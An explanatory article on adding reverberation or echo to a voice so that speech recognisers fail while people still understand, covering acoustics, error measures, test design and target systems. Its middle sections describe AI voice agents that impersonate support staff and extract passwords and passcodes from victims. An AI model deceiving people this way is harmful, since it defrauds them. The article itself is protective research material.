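# Using reverberation and echo to hinder speech recognition while people can still understand

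## What rooms and echoes do to recorded speech

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser here, converts spoken words into text. Recognisers write captions and meeting minutes. They are also the first stage of most voice agents, which hold spoken conversations by passing the recognised text to a language model and reading the reply aloud with a speech synthesiser. Some speakers don't want their words recognised, such as a person on the phone with an automated scam caller or someone in a meeting that another participant is transcribing without permission. One proposed defence is to alter the voice as a room would, by adding reverberation (the dense, decaying reflections that follow a sound indoors) or echo (one or a few separate delayed copies of the sound), in the hope that the recogniser fails while a human listener still follows the words. The idea is plausible because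 people cope with speech in most ordinary rooms, but developers now train recognisers on reverberant recordings as well, so the defence has to be tested.

### From sound to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 a second for recorded speech and 8,000 on a traditional telephone line. A recogniser first cuts the list into short overlapping frames. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). For each frame, the software measures the energy in about a hundred frequency bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each measurement. The result, called the log-mel spectrum, is in effect a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels, appear as bright bands,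 and a consonant such as "t" appears as a short gap followed by a burst.

A neural network turns this picture into text. Whisper's first layers combine three neighbouring frames at a time, about 40 milliseconds of sound, long enough to cover the closing or release of a consonant. An encoder then relates frames across the whole recording, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, using the encoder's output and the words it has already written. The decoder has therefore learned a lot about which words tend to follow which. Where the sound is damaged, it may recover the right word from context, or it may produce a wrong one that still reads naturally.

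Whisper needs a stretch of audio before it can start transcribing. Jurafsky and Martin describe a different family of recognisers for live captioning and voice agents, which need text while the speaker is still talking. The simplest kind, CTC (connectionist temporal classification), picks a letter or a blank for each audio frame separately and then merges repeats, so it can run from left to right. It has no built-in knowledge of word sequences, so developers add a language model or use a variant that keeps track of the text so far. A distortion that makes a recording unusable for one of these designs won't necessarily do the same for the other.

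### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's text with a correct transcript in the way that needs the fewest changes, and counts them:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "my account ends in four nine two" and the recogniser outputs "my count ends in for nine". It has misrecognised "account" and "four" and dropped "two". These two substitutions and one deletion in seven words give a WER of 43%. The formula weights every word equally, although a fraudster would want the digits, and a language model applied afterwards could easily change "for" back to "four". Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives content words more weight but have not agreed on one that works for every application.

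WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words as errors. *ASR Jammer Human Pleasentness Demo* is a page of sound samples from a jammer, a system that alters or masks speech so that a recogniser fails. Whisper's transcript of one altered sentence there has a WER of 1.21 (23 errors in 19 words). A low WER can also hide the loss of an important phrase, as in another version of the same sentence, where "scientific arguments" came out as "science-based gardens" at a WER of only 0.15.

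WER also depends on how the text is prepared before scoring. Scorers usually standardise numerals, contractions and spelling. Otherwise, a correct "492" counts as three errors against "four nine two". For example, Whisper got two words wrong in a fourteen-word sentence on the demo page, but the listed WER is 0.21, which is three errors in fourteen. The third error is apparently a comma that Whisper left out.

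Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mega-ASR* that the best recognisers have error rates near 1% on widely used benchmarks, but typically 10 to 30% in real acoustic conditions. They also observed that most errors are confusions between single words until the rate reaches around 30%, above which recognisers miss whole stretches of speech or invent text.

### The impulse response

An impulse response is what a microphone in a room would record after a single ideal click. *Room Acoustics (lecture notes)* (Masovic, 2018) treats a room as a linear, time-invariant system, meaning that sounds add together without affecting one another and nothing relevant in the room changes while they travel. Rooms normally meet both conditions, though someone walking about breaks the second at least slightly. When both hold, the impulse response determines everything the room does to a sound between one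 source position and one microphone position.

The operation that applies it is convolution. Write x for the dry speech (speech without any room), h for the impulse response and y for the recording. Then

y[n] = Σ x[k] h[n − k], summed over all k

Each sample of dry speech acts as a tiny click that sets off its own copy of the impulse response h, scaled by the sample's value. The recording is the sum of these copies. For example, if the dry signal is 2, 1, 3 and h is 1, 0, 0.5, the first sample contributes 2, 0, 1; the second contributes 1, 0, 0.5, starting one place later; and the third contributes 3, 0, 1.5, starting two places later. The sum is 2, 1, 4, 0.5, 1.5. It is longer than the input, and its third value is the third input sample plus half of the first.

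A real impulse response lasting 0.8 seconds has 12,800 values at 16,000 samples a second, so each moment of the recording can contain traces of 12,800 earlier moments of speech. The number of operations needed to calculate the convolution directly grows with the square of the length N, but *Room Impulse Response Synthesis via Differentiable Feedback Delay Networks* (2025) points to the usual shortcut through the frequency domain, where it grows only as N log N. Convolution suits a jammer because the same h works on any sentence, without knowing the words in advance, and because software can use any list of numbers as h, including one that no room could produce.

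*AcoustiVision Pro* (Goswami, 2026) divides the impulse response of an ordinary room into three parts, but warns that the boundaries are loose. The direct sound arrives first, by the shortest path. Early reflections follow after one or a few bounces, typically within the first 50 to 80 milliseconds. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so a reflection that arrives 50 milliseconds after the direct sound has travelled about 17 metres further. Early reflections are sparse. A box-shaped room produces six from single bounces, one for each surface, and a few dozen once double bounces are included. Late reverberation comes last, when the reflections are so numerous and close together that they merge into a smooth decay.

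Late reverberation is the part that causes trouble for a recogniser that works in short frames. *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (Nigam, 2016) notes that features come from windows of 10 to 40 milliseconds, while reverberation in typical homes and offices takes 200 to 1,000 milliseconds to die away. One loud vowel therefore leaks into dozens of later frames. It may mask a quiet consonant that follows, and it fills the silent gap that marks a "t" or a "k". In a log-mel spectrogram, the formants smear forward in time, so a frame shows the current sound together with several previous ones.

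### Reverberation time, direct-to-reverberant ratio and clarity

Three numbers describe most of this, and each captures something that the other two miss.

Reverberation time (RT60) is the time the reflected sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, a factor of a million in energy. Background noise usually hides the end of so long a fall, so acousticians measure part of it and extrapolate. For each moment t they add up the energy still to come in the impulse response, the integral of h²(τ) from t to infinity, and plot it in decibels relative to its starting value. A straight line fitted between −5 and −35 decibels and extended to −60 gives RT60. The fit skips the first 5 decibels because the direct sound and the earliest reflections do not follow the later slope. If the energy falls exponentially, as exp(−λt), then

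RT60 = 6 ln 10 / λ ≈ 13.8 / λ

*Statistical foundations of revised reverberation theory for a diffuse sound field* (2026) explains that the conversion still describes the late slope when the beginning of the decay is irregular. People may notice the beginning most, though, because running speech rarely pauses long enough to expose the whole decay. Masovic's notes link perceived reverberance to the first 10 decibels of decay. In one room measured in those notes, the first 10 decibels fell at a rate equivalent to a reverberation time of 1.8 seconds, while the later slope gave 2.8 seconds.

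The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) compares the energy of the direct sound with that of all the reflections:

DRR = 10 log10(direct energy / reflected energy)

At a direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) of 0 decibels, the direct and reverberant sound have equal energy. Deciding where the direct sound ends is difficult, and a DRR reported without the window used is hard to reproduce. Goswami (2026) uses a window of 2.5 milliseconds around the first arrival in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, a collection of speech with simulated reverberation, and cautions that some earlier work counts everything up to 50 milliseconds as direct. With the narrow window, the collection's values range from −142 to 31 decibels, and the lowest come from simulated responses with hardly any direct peak.

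The clarity index (C50) draws the line at 50 milliseconds:

C50 = 10 log10(energy in the first 50 ms / energy after 50 ms)

The choice of 50 milliseconds comes from human hearing: *Spatial Reverberation and Dereverberation using an Acoustic Multiple-Input Multiple-Output System* (2024) notes that people perceive reflections within that time as a colouring of the direct sound and that these reflections help them understand it. For a purely exponential decay, C50 follows from RT60 alone. The share of energy that remains after 50 milliseconds is exp(−13.8 × 0.05 / RT60), and so

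C50 = 10 log10(exp(13.8 × 0.05 / RT60) − 1)

This crosses zero at an RT60 of almost exactly one second, where the sound loses 3 decibels, half its energy, every 50 milliseconds.

The same decay also flattens the rise and fall of loudness that separates syllables. Masovic models speech energy as a steady level plus a regular fluctuation, and derives how much of the fluctuation remains after a given impulse response. For exponential decay and a fluctuation that repeats F times a second, the remaining fraction is 1 / √(1 + (2πF × RT60 / 13.8)²). The table gives this fraction for four fluctuations a second, roughly the rate of syllables.

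| RT60 | C50 | Fall in level after 100 ms | Syllable swell that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 s | 6.6 dB | 15 dB | 81% |
| 0.8 s | 1.4 dB | 7.5 dB | 57% |
| 2.0 s | −3.9 dB | 3 dB | 27% |

These figures leave out any extra strength in the direct sound, which in practice changes them a lot. If the direct sound carries as much energy as all the reflections together (a DRR of 0 decibels), C50 at an RT60 of 0.8 seconds rises from 1.4 to 5.7 decibels. DRR depends heavily on where the source and microphone stand, as the measurements in *dEchorate* (2021) illustrate, while RT60 mainly describes the late, diffuse sound. In the single room of *HOMULA-RIR* (2024), C50 fell from 2.5 decibels in the front row to −6.8 at the back.

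An effect described only as "0.8 seconds of reverb" is underspecified. In *Predicting word error rate for reverberant speech*, Gamper, Emmanouilidou and colleagues (2019) tested which room measures correlate with recognition errors, using four recognisers of the time and a pool of 15,167 measured impulse responses. Clarity and closely related measures predicted word error rate best, and the correlation with C50 averaged 0.78. That exact figure may not hold in other conditions, because the recognisers are old and the tests included no background noise. A designer who reports RT60, DRR and C50 together gives others a fair chance of reproducing the effect.

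### A single echo

The simplest artificial effect adds one delayed, weaker copy of the voice to itself:

y[n] = x[n] + a x[n − D]

Here a is the relative strength of the copy and D is the delay in samples. The impulse response has only two non-zero values, 1 and a. The copy reinforces the original at frequencies where it arrives in step and partly cancels it where it arrives half a cycle late. For a delay of T seconds, the gain at frequency f is √(1 + a² + 2a cos(2πfT)). With a = 0.5, the gain varies between 1.5 and 0.5, or +3.5 and −6 decibels. Neighbouring peaks are 1/T apart, which is 100 hertz for a delay of 10 milliseconds and 10 hertz for a delay of 100 milliseconds.

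Both delays produce the same ripple in the spectrum, differing only in spacing, but they affect a recogniser's frames differently. A 25-millisecond frame can separate frequencies about 40 hertz apart at best. The 10-millisecond delay produces ripples 100 hertz apart, which therefore show up within a frame, at least in the narrow low-frequency bands, as a change of tone colour that stays the same throughout the recording. The 100-millisecond delay produces ripples 10 hertz apart, which are too fine to show up within a frame. Instead, each sound returns ten frames later at half its amplitude, on top of whatever the speaker is saying by then. A weak consonant can easily be more than 6 decibels quieter than an earlier vowel, so the vowel's echo can be louder than the consonant it overlaps.

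The room measures fit such an effect poorly. With a = 0.5, the DRR is 6 decibels whether the delay is 10 or 100 milliseconds. C50 is also 6 decibels at 100 milliseconds, but it is infinite at 10 milliseconds because no energy arrives after the first 50 milliseconds. RT60 is not meaningful here because the energy drops in two steps, leaving no slope to fit. It becomes meaningful if the delayed output is fed back into the delay, so that y[n] = x[n] + a y[n − D]. This produces a train of echoes, each weaker than the last by the factor a, which dies away only if |a| < 1. With a = 0.5 and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the train loses 6 decibels at each repeat and takes about one second to fall by 60 decibels.

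### Noise and telephone echo

Additive noise, such as the sound of a fan or a passing car, is unrelated to the speech, and a speaker can overcome it by talking louder. In a reverberant room, talking louder makes the reflections louder by the same amount, so the DRR does not change. Noise-suppression software often relies on the noise being steady or unrelated to the voice. Nigam points out that reverberation changes as the speech changes and correlates with it, so methods for ordinary noise do not transfer directly. The correlation can also help the recogniser's operator, because the disturbance consists of delayed copies of the speech the operator is trying to recover.

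Telephone engineers also use "echo" to mean a speaker's own voice coming back late. This happens where a two-wire telephone line meets the network's separate paths for each direction, because part of the incoming voice leaks into the outgoing path. It also happens when a loudspeaker is close to a microphone. An echo canceller uses the incoming signal as a reference to estimate how it leaks back, then predicts the leak and subtracts it. If a caller's device mixes an echo into the caller's outgoing voice, that echo travels in the same direction as the speech, and the speech without the echo never leaves the device, so the canceller has no reference for predicting the echo.

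## Deciding who must understand, who must not, and how to measure it

A jammer has to alter a voice so that the person at the other end of the line can still understand it but a speech recogniser fails. Most of the design depends on whose recogniser it is and what its operator wants from the speech, so the designer settles these questions before choosing a reverberation time or echo delay.

### Automated scam callers

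Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a complete scam caller, ViKing, out of commercial services. They wanted to know whether software could take over voice phishing, in which a caller tricks people into giving up information. The operator supplies a phone number, the victim's name and a persona, such as an IT support specialist who needs a password. Once the victim answers, the software repeats four steps until the call ends:

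1. Google's Speech to Text turns the victim's words into text and detects when the victim has stopped speaking.
2. The software adds this text to the record of the conversation and sends it, with the persona's instructions, to the language model GPT-4 Turbo.
3. The model writes a reply, which goes to a speech synthesiser word by word.
4. The synthetic voice plays down the line, and recognition resumes when it finishes.

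The recogniser is the only part of this chain that handles the victim's voice. If its text is wrong, the language model has only the earlier conversation to go on. (Some newer agents pass the sound directly to the language model, and a later section deals with those.)

To test ViKing, Figueiredo and colleagues paid 240 people to play a company secretary and take three calls, one of them malicious. The malicious caller asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all of which were invented for the test. In total, 124 people (52%) gave the information away. The rate was 77% among the 60 participants who had no warning and 33% among the 60 who had the strongest one. The participants had nothing of their own to lose, so real victims may behave differently. Afterwards, 82% of participants said they had recognised an AI immediately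 or after a few exchanges. Each attempted scam call cost about $0.39.

ViKing had trouble with dictated passwords and numbers. People say these in uneven bursts, and the software often mistook a pause for the end of the answer and interrupted. This happened in 45 of 720 calls, and password calls with these interruptions failed more often.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested what happens after a victim agrees to cooperate. Their agent could operate a web browser as well as talk. They played a credulous victim and ran five scams five times each. The agent completed 36% of the runs overall, with success rates from 20% for a bank transfer to 60% for stealing a Gmail login. For many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a wrong username or password. The sample is only 25 runs and recognisers have improved since,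 but the result is direct evidence that a recognition error can stop a scam.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic scam voices, treats such experiments as proof that automated scam calls are feasible at scale. It also cites ScamAgent, a system that tracks a conversation over many turns. Criminals have since used voice agents. *Exposing AnonyMousKIT*, by the security company SOCRadar, analyses a criminal service that helps thieves unlock stolen iPhones. SOCRadar recovered records of 200 AI calls made from August 2025 to May 2026, at a total cost of $19.24. Of these, 179 went to Brazil. Victims hung up on half of the 200 calls, and the median call lasted 22 seconds.

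One of the transcripts matters for testing because it shows that an error in one utterance is not enough to protect a passcode. The agent, posing as "Alice" from Apple Support, asked for the phone's passcode, and the victim said only "twenty-five zero". The agent repeated this as "two hundred and fifty", asked for the rest, and then read the whole code back for the victim to confirm.

Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a similar criminal product, ATHR, which sells for $4,000 plus 10% of profits. Its victims receive an email about a supposed account problem and call the number in it. The agent's script leads up to a six-digit verification code. A jammer that switches on only for incoming calls would miss this scam because the victim places the call.

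ATHR can also route the call to a human operator, who will understand the altered voice as well as anyone else does. Human operators may be the larger part of the problem. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) reports a talk by Eric Huber, a fraud investigator at TD Bank, who stressed that the tools he showed help human workers carry out scams but do not automate them. Altering the voice also does nothing to stop AnonyMousKIT's recorded call, in which the victim types the passcode on the keypad, or its AI calls, which direct victims to a web page that collects their Apple ID.

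For these reasons, nobody can estimate the value of a jammer from fraud statistics. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion for 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Tech-support fraud accounts for $2.13 billion and government impersonation for $798 million, and scammers commonly run both by phone. Losses in complaints that mention AI in any form total $893 million, of which $632 million is from investment fraud. AI-related losses are $19.5 million for tech-support fraud and $7.1 million for government impersonation. The report has no crime type or descriptor specifically for calls by voice agents. The FBI also believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved. The general totals greatly overestimate the losses a jammer could prevent, and the AI figures may underestimate them.

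### Transcription without consent

The unwanted recogniser may also belong to someone the speaker is happy to talk to. AI notetakers typically join an online meeting as a participant or connect to the meeting software to get the audio, according to lawyers at MoFo, an American law firm. Others run on one participant's computer and never show up in the meeting. Mehta (2026), in issue *#38* of the newsletter *Week in Voice AI*, reports hearing from many executives and investors that this is common in the technology industry. Undisclosed recording is unlawful in the American states that require every party's consent, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* points out, but a speaker who doesn't know about a recording can't object to it.

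Several developers offered technical defences in 2026. In March the startup Deveillance began taking pre-orders for Spectre I, a $1,199 portable device. The company claims that the device emits an inaudible signal that prevents every microphone in range from capturing intelligible speech, according to Android Authority's *This device claims it can make your conversations unrecordable for maximum privacy* (2026). In September Deveillance released Kalypta, an app that adds generated noise to the user's voice in online meetings, and its announcement drew more than two million views. Nullify is a free app that detects notetakers and alters the voice. Its developer, Pelleri, says in *Nullify* that the app makes transcripts useless while the speaker sounds normal to people.

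Kalypta's reception shows why such claims need testing. Mehta found that the demonstration worked but that the noise was at times too loud and distracting to hear the speaker properly. One viewer complained that they could not understand the speaker at all, and said that the social network X had transcribed the video anyway. Neither the demonstration video nor one viewer's complaint can substitute for a listening test.

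Bulk transcription is harder to hinder than an agent on a live call. The agent has to respond within a couple of seconds, while someone with a stored recording can run it through several recognisers, clean it up first, or wait for a better model. Recording devices in the room are harder still to hinder. Mehta tried a ring-shaped notetaker whose light was too faint to show other people that it was recording. The voice reaches such a device directly through the air, so software cannot alter it on the way, and a jammer can only add sound to the room.

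### What each case requires

| Unwanted recogniser | What its operator wants | Chances after a failure | Where a jammer can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam caller's voice agent | A few exact items, such as a code or password | Several, by asking again | On the voice before it leaves the phone |
| Meeting notetaker or bulk transcriber | Topics, names, figures, decisions | Unlimited if the audio is kept | On the voice before it leaves the phone or computer |
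| Recording device in the room | The same | The same | Only through added sound in the room |

A person who answers a scam call never sees the agent's transcript, so they cannot try variations of the distortion and keep the one that causes the most errors. The scammer can also switch to another recogniser overnight. The distortion therefore has to be zero-query, meaning that its designer sees no output from the recogniser it targets. Designers can still practise on other recognisers. Deveillance, for example, trained Kalypta's noise generator with open models such as Whisper and Nvidia's Canary. Designers then need to measure whether the effect carries over to an unseen recogniser.

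The distortion must also be universal, meaning that a single version fixed in advance works on any utterance. On a live call, the phone transmits the start of a sentence before the speaker finishes it, so the software cannot wait for the whole sentence and calculate a distortion for it. A fixed impulse response meets this requirement, but because it stays constant, an operator with a stored recording can more easily estimate and remove it.

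Processing must add little delay, because a jammer adds that delay to every exchange between two people. In ViKing's calls, the average pause before a reply was 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of cases, and about 75% of participants still noticed at least occasional lag. An echo that arrives 100 milliseconds after the voice does not add to the processing delay, because the direct sound goes out immediately.

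Finally, the altered voice must be tolerable for as long as the conversation lasts. ViKing's malicious calls averaged less than two minutes. An effect that a stranger will put up with for two minutes could be unbearable in an hour-long meeting with colleagues, even if they understand every word.

### Who bears the cost, and who else benefits

A jammer alters the user's voice for the person on the other end of the call. Someone who answers an unknown number can't tell at first whether the call is a scam, so the jammer has to run from the start, and a pharmacist or a grandchild calling from a new number hears the altered voice too. Many people with hearing loss, and many who are listening in a second language, have more trouble understanding degraded speech. Such listeners are not rare in the group that most needs protection. People over 60 reported about half of all losses from tech-support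 fraud and government impersonation in the FBI's figures, and many of their friends are presumably of a similar age.

The better a jammer works, the more it harms people who depend on live captions, an objection someone raised when Kalypta came out. Mehta suggests that a person with a hearing impairment could say they need a notetaker, so that others switch off their jammers. That would work among considerate colleagues, but the person would have to disclose a disability to everyone in the meeting. A jammer also spoils transcripts that everyone has agreed to, such as minutes. It can also hinder legitimate voice agents, such as the personal assistants Instinct and Muse, which according to Mehta could make phone calls for their users by September 2026.

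A fraudster can run the same jamming software. In *Robot Operator*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a home robot that answers the phone, transcribes the caller with Faster Whisper (a faster implementation of Whisper) and looks for terms such as "account", "police" and "virus". It gives a warning if half the sentences in a three-minute period fit fraud patterns it has learned, and otherwise its screen shows the call as safe. If a jammer garbled the caller's words for the recogniser, the robot could label a scam as safe even though the person at home understood every word.

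*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) presents another protective system, which predicts the scammer's next move during a call and shows it to the other person. It too depends on an accurate record of the scammer's words. Screening software could treat an unreadable transcript as suspicious, but it would then flag honest users of jammers. A developer could limit a jammer to calls that its user answers, though anyone could remove that limit from an open-source app such as Nullify.

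### Testing the machine side

A designer should write down the pass mark before choosing an effect, because reverberation and echo have so many adjustable settings that some combination will look good by chance on almost any small set of recordings.

To measure machine recognition, the test needs several recognisers, including an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper, a streaming model of the kind that live agents use, and a commercial service trained for telephone speech. At least some of them should not have been used to design the alteration. Each one transcribes the clean and altered versions of the same recordings, sent through the same telephone coding and scored with the same rules for numerals and punctuation. The lowest WER on the altered speech is a safer pass mark than the average across recognisers, because the operator can pick the one that makes the fewest errors.

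WER alone will not show whether a scam fails. The test material should include digits, names, addresses and spelled-out passwords, with a separate count of how many of these items the recogniser gets completely right. Suppose it still gets 80% of single digits right and errors are independent. It then gets a six-digit code right 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time, which looks like good protection. But an agent that reads the code back, as "Alice" did, gets another attempt whenever the victim says no. Its chance of having the code is 46% after two attempts and 60% after three:

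P(code obtained within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p⁶)ᵏ

Here p is the accuracy for a single digit. In practice, a recogniser may repeat the same mistake with the same speaker, which makes further attempts less useful. But an agent can combine the digits it got right in different attempts, or ask for them one at a time. Measuring the net effect requires running whole calls with a working agent and counting how many end with the correct code.

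Studies of jammers often report a success rate, the share of utterances whose transcript counts as spoiled. This rate depends heavily on the WER threshold. For example, ten utterances might have WERs of 5, 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 45, 55, 80 and 120%, an average of 42%. If "spoiled" means a WER above 20%, the success rate is 70%. With a threshold of 50% it is 30%, and with a threshold of 100% it is 10%.

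Short utterances further distort a success rate based on a WER threshold. One error in a three-word answer gives a WER of 33%, which exceeds a 30% threshold, whereas a twenty-word sentence needs seven errors to exceed it. A study should therefore state its threshold, give the distribution of WER, and report the "success rate" for unaltered speech. If 15% of clean telephone recordings already exceed the threshold, a jammer that reaches 40% accounts for only 25 percentage points.

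### Testing the human side

Intelligibility is the share of words a listener gets right, and the straightforward way to measure it is to have people type what they hear. Each listener hears a sentence only once, because a caller would hear it once unless they asked for it again, and replay would inflate the scores. The experimenter scores keywords chosen beforehand, usually the content words, and for this purpose adds digits and names. Nobody should hear the same sentence in two conditions, since they may remember it. Different groups of listeners can hear the sentences in different conditions, so that every sentence is tested in each condition.

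Suppose 20 listeners each hear 50 keywords and get 94% of them right. With 1,000 independent answers, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. The answers are not independent, however. Someone who mishears one word is more likely to mishear others, because of their hearing, their headphones or their command of the language. If each listener gives m answers, and the correlation between answers from the same listener is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a small correlation of 0.05 makes this factor 3.45 and widens the margin to 2.7 points. Recruiting 40 listeners for 25 keywords each would produce the same number of answers with a margin of 2.2 points. More listeners are generally worth more than more words per listener.

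A score of 94% also needs a comparison with clean speech. If the same people would get 98% without the jammer, the altered voice has tripled their errors, from 2% to 6%. If digits were as hard as other keywords, listeners at 94% would get a six-digit code entirely right only 69% of the time. Digits are usually easier because there are only ten, but this should be tested. The pass mark should limit the loss relative to clean speech, for instance to five percentage points at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. It should apply separately to older listeners, listeners with hearing loss and non-native listeners, because the average can be good even when one group can no longer use the phone.

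People can also score high by straining to hear, so listeners should rate effort and pleasantness on separate scales and say whether they trust the voice. One person who heard Kalypta's demonstration said that such a voice in an interview would suggest a deepfake. These ratings cannot make up for words that listeners miss, but they can rule out an effect that listeners understand and would still hang up on. The same standard applies to the listener study behind EchoGuard, a jammer discussed later.

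### Why quality scores cannot replace listeners

Listening tests are slow, so developers often use scores calculated by software instead. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) uses a model of hearing to compare an altered recording with the clean original and predict how people would rate its quality. Engineers developed it to measure how telephone coding and network faults affect speech. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) tracks the level of each recording in 15 frequency bands, correlates the two over segments of about 0.4 seconds, and averages the results.

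Both are useful for discarding bad candidates early, but neither gives the percentage of words understood. Converting a STOI score to that percentage requires a curve fitted to results from real listeners, and a curve fitted to noisy speech may be wrong for reverberant speech. An average over a whole recording also barely changes when one digit becomes unintelligible.

Room effects cause a particular problem because both scores compare the recordings moment by moment. Delaying an entire recording by 50 milliseconds does not make it harder to understand, but it shifts a loudness fluctuation of four cycles a second by a fifth of a cycle, or 72 degrees, and the correlation drops to cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Software can correct a simple delay by lining the recordings up first. If an artificial impulse response has several equally strong peaks, there is no obvious place to line them up, so the score may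 drop because of a harmless effect or depend on an arbitrary choice of alignment.

If the designer tunes the jammer for a high STOI, the search may find effects that raise the score without making the speech easier to understand. The score is then no longer independent evidence of intelligibility. Another recogniser can't replace human listeners either, because a jammer is meant to make recognisers fail on speech that people can still understand.

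### The noise control

Even if an effect passes the tests for both people and speech recognizers, plain noise might have done the same. The test therefore needs a control in which the same sentences carry steady noise with the average spectrum of speech, at several levels. At one of these levels, the noise should be as loud as the reflections that the jammer adds. All versions, including the clean one, should be adjusted to play at the same overall loudness. Otherwise, an effect with a DRR of 0 decibels would double the energy of the voice, making it about 3 decibels stronger, and the added loudness alone could help listeners.

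Plotting listeners' keyword accuracy against the recogniser's WER at each noise level gives a curve. A room effect whose result falls on this curve is no more selective than a noise generator. For example, if people still identify 90% of the keywords in noise that raises the WER to 40%, a room effect with the same WER is worth using only if they identify clearly more than 90%.

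## Why people follow reverberant speech that confuses a recogniser

A room effect can work better than plain noise only if listeners cope with reflections in ways that a recogniser does not. Hearing research has identified several such ways, but some need two ears and so do not help on a phone call, which carries one channel. The usual explanation for recognisers' failures is that they analyse speech in slices much shorter than the reverberation. This accounts well for the failures of 1990s recognisers, but less well for those of today's networks, which can compare slices across a whole recording.

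### Early reflections

Reflections that arrive within the first 50 milliseconds help people understand speech. They fuse with the direct sound and make the voice effectively louder, rather than being heard as separate events. People with hearing loss also benefit, according to the systematic review *Adaptation to Reverberation for Speech Perception* (Tsironis, Vlahou and colleagues, 2024).

In 1964 Lochner and Burger found that one reflection 5 decibels weaker than the direct sound raised the effective level of speech by about 1.2 decibels if it arrived within 40 milliseconds. Adding the energies of the two sounds predicts about the same gain, 10 log10(1 + 10^−0.5) ≈ 1.2 decibels. Arweiler (2010), in *Speech intelligibility enhancement by early reflections*, notes that the result came from a test with a single reflection, very quiet speech and no background noise.

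In the precedence effect, a listener who hears copies of a sound from several directions places the source in the direction of the first arrival and discounts the location cues in the rest. This keeps a talker in a room from seeming to stand in several places at once, but it does not itself make the words clearer.

Later reflections mask weak consonants and fill the gaps in "t" and "k". Tsironis and colleagues report that "p" and weak fricatives such as "f" are also vulnerable, while "s" and "sh" are less affected because they have strong energy at high frequencies. Steady vowels are also less affected. Consonants at the end of a word are harder to recognise than those at the beginning because the preceding vowel runs over them. "Six", with an "s" at both ends, should therefore remain clearer than "five" in reverberant speech. Reverberation reduces understanding more for children, older adults,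 non-native listeners and people with hearing loss than for young native listeners with normal hearing. Even slight reverberation makes speech harder to understand for people with cochlear implants.

### Getting used to a room

Listeners also adapt to reverberation. Watkins (2005) demonstrated this in *Perceptual compensation for effects of reverberation in speech identification*, using the words "sir" and "stir", which differ mainly in the brief gap that the "t" leaves after the "s". Watkins made 11 sounds ranging from one word to the other and placed them in the phrase "OK, next you'll get ... to click on". Listeners heard the phrase and the test word as if the speaker were either 0.32 metres away, with little reverberation, or 10 metres away, with a lot.

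When only the test word had the distant reverberation, listeners reported "sir" more often, because reflections had filled the gap. When the phrase had it too, they went back to hearing "stir", even though the gap was just as full. They had apparently learned enough about the room from the phrase to discount the room's effect on the word.

Nielsen and Dau (2010), in *Revisiting perceptual compensation for effects of reverberation in speech identification*, questioned this interpretation and suggested that the pronounced rise and fall of loudness in a dry phrase makes the weaker fluctuations of the reverberant word harder to notice. If so, the reverberant phrase only does less harm than the dry one rather than helping, and removing the phrase altogether should not increase errors. Beeston, Brown and Watkins (2014), in *Perceptual compensation for the effects of reverberation on consonant identification*,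 replaced the phrase with silence, and listeners made more mistakes than they did after a phrase with matching reverberation. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from listeners adapting to the reverberation.

Brandewie and Zahorik measured the benefit for whole words. Listeners identified a colour and a number in spoken commands in a simulated room, with noise coming from one side. In one condition, the room stayed the same throughout. In the other, it changed at random from trial to trial and the command had no introductory phrase. Word recognition was 18% better in the first condition. *Adaptation to room acoustics and its effect of speech understanding* (Zahorik, 2019) gives the same benefit as 2 to 3 decibels, meaning that listeners could follow speech that much weaker relative to the noise.

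Listeners adapt to a room's reverberation in about a second, although in one experiment they took between 0.85 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the noise level. The adaptation is strongest at reverberation times of 0.4 to 1 second, which are common indoors, and weakens in stronger reverberation. Tsironis and colleagues describe an experiment without noise in which keeping the room consistent improved consonant recognition by 5 to 7% at an RT60 of 2.5 seconds, but by only 1 to 2% at slightly over 3 seconds.

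A jammer could switch to a new impulse response every second or two, which would give the recogniser's operator less time to estimate and remove each one. But the designer has a reason to keep the effect constant during a call, because listeners would have to adapt again after every switch. In the experiment without noise, people could do worse after a lead-in from a different room than with no lead-in. Non-native listeners may be especially sensitive to such changes. The only study to test them used a Japanese contrast between short and long vowels. When the room varied at random, non-native listeners categorised the vowels differently, while native listeners' answers stayed the same.

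### Separating the voice from the room

In a reverberant room, the ear receives the voice s convolved with the room's impulse response h, y = h ∗ s. Many combinations of h and s would produce the same y, so y alone does not determine either one. In *Statistics of natural reverberation enable perceptual separation of sound and space*, Traer and McDermott (2016) investigated whether people separate the two by knowing what real rooms sound like.

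To get a fair sample of everyday places, the researchers sent seven volunteers 24 text messages a day at random times for two weeks, asking where they were. They then took a loudspeaker and a recorder to those places and measured impulse responses at 271 locations, including restaurants, cars, bathrooms, street corners and forests. The responses were surprisingly alike. Within about 50 milliseconds the separate reflections gave way to a noise-like tail, and the energy in each frequency band then fell exponentially. The decay was slowest between 200 and 2,000 hertz, and it varied more across frequencies in more reverberant places.

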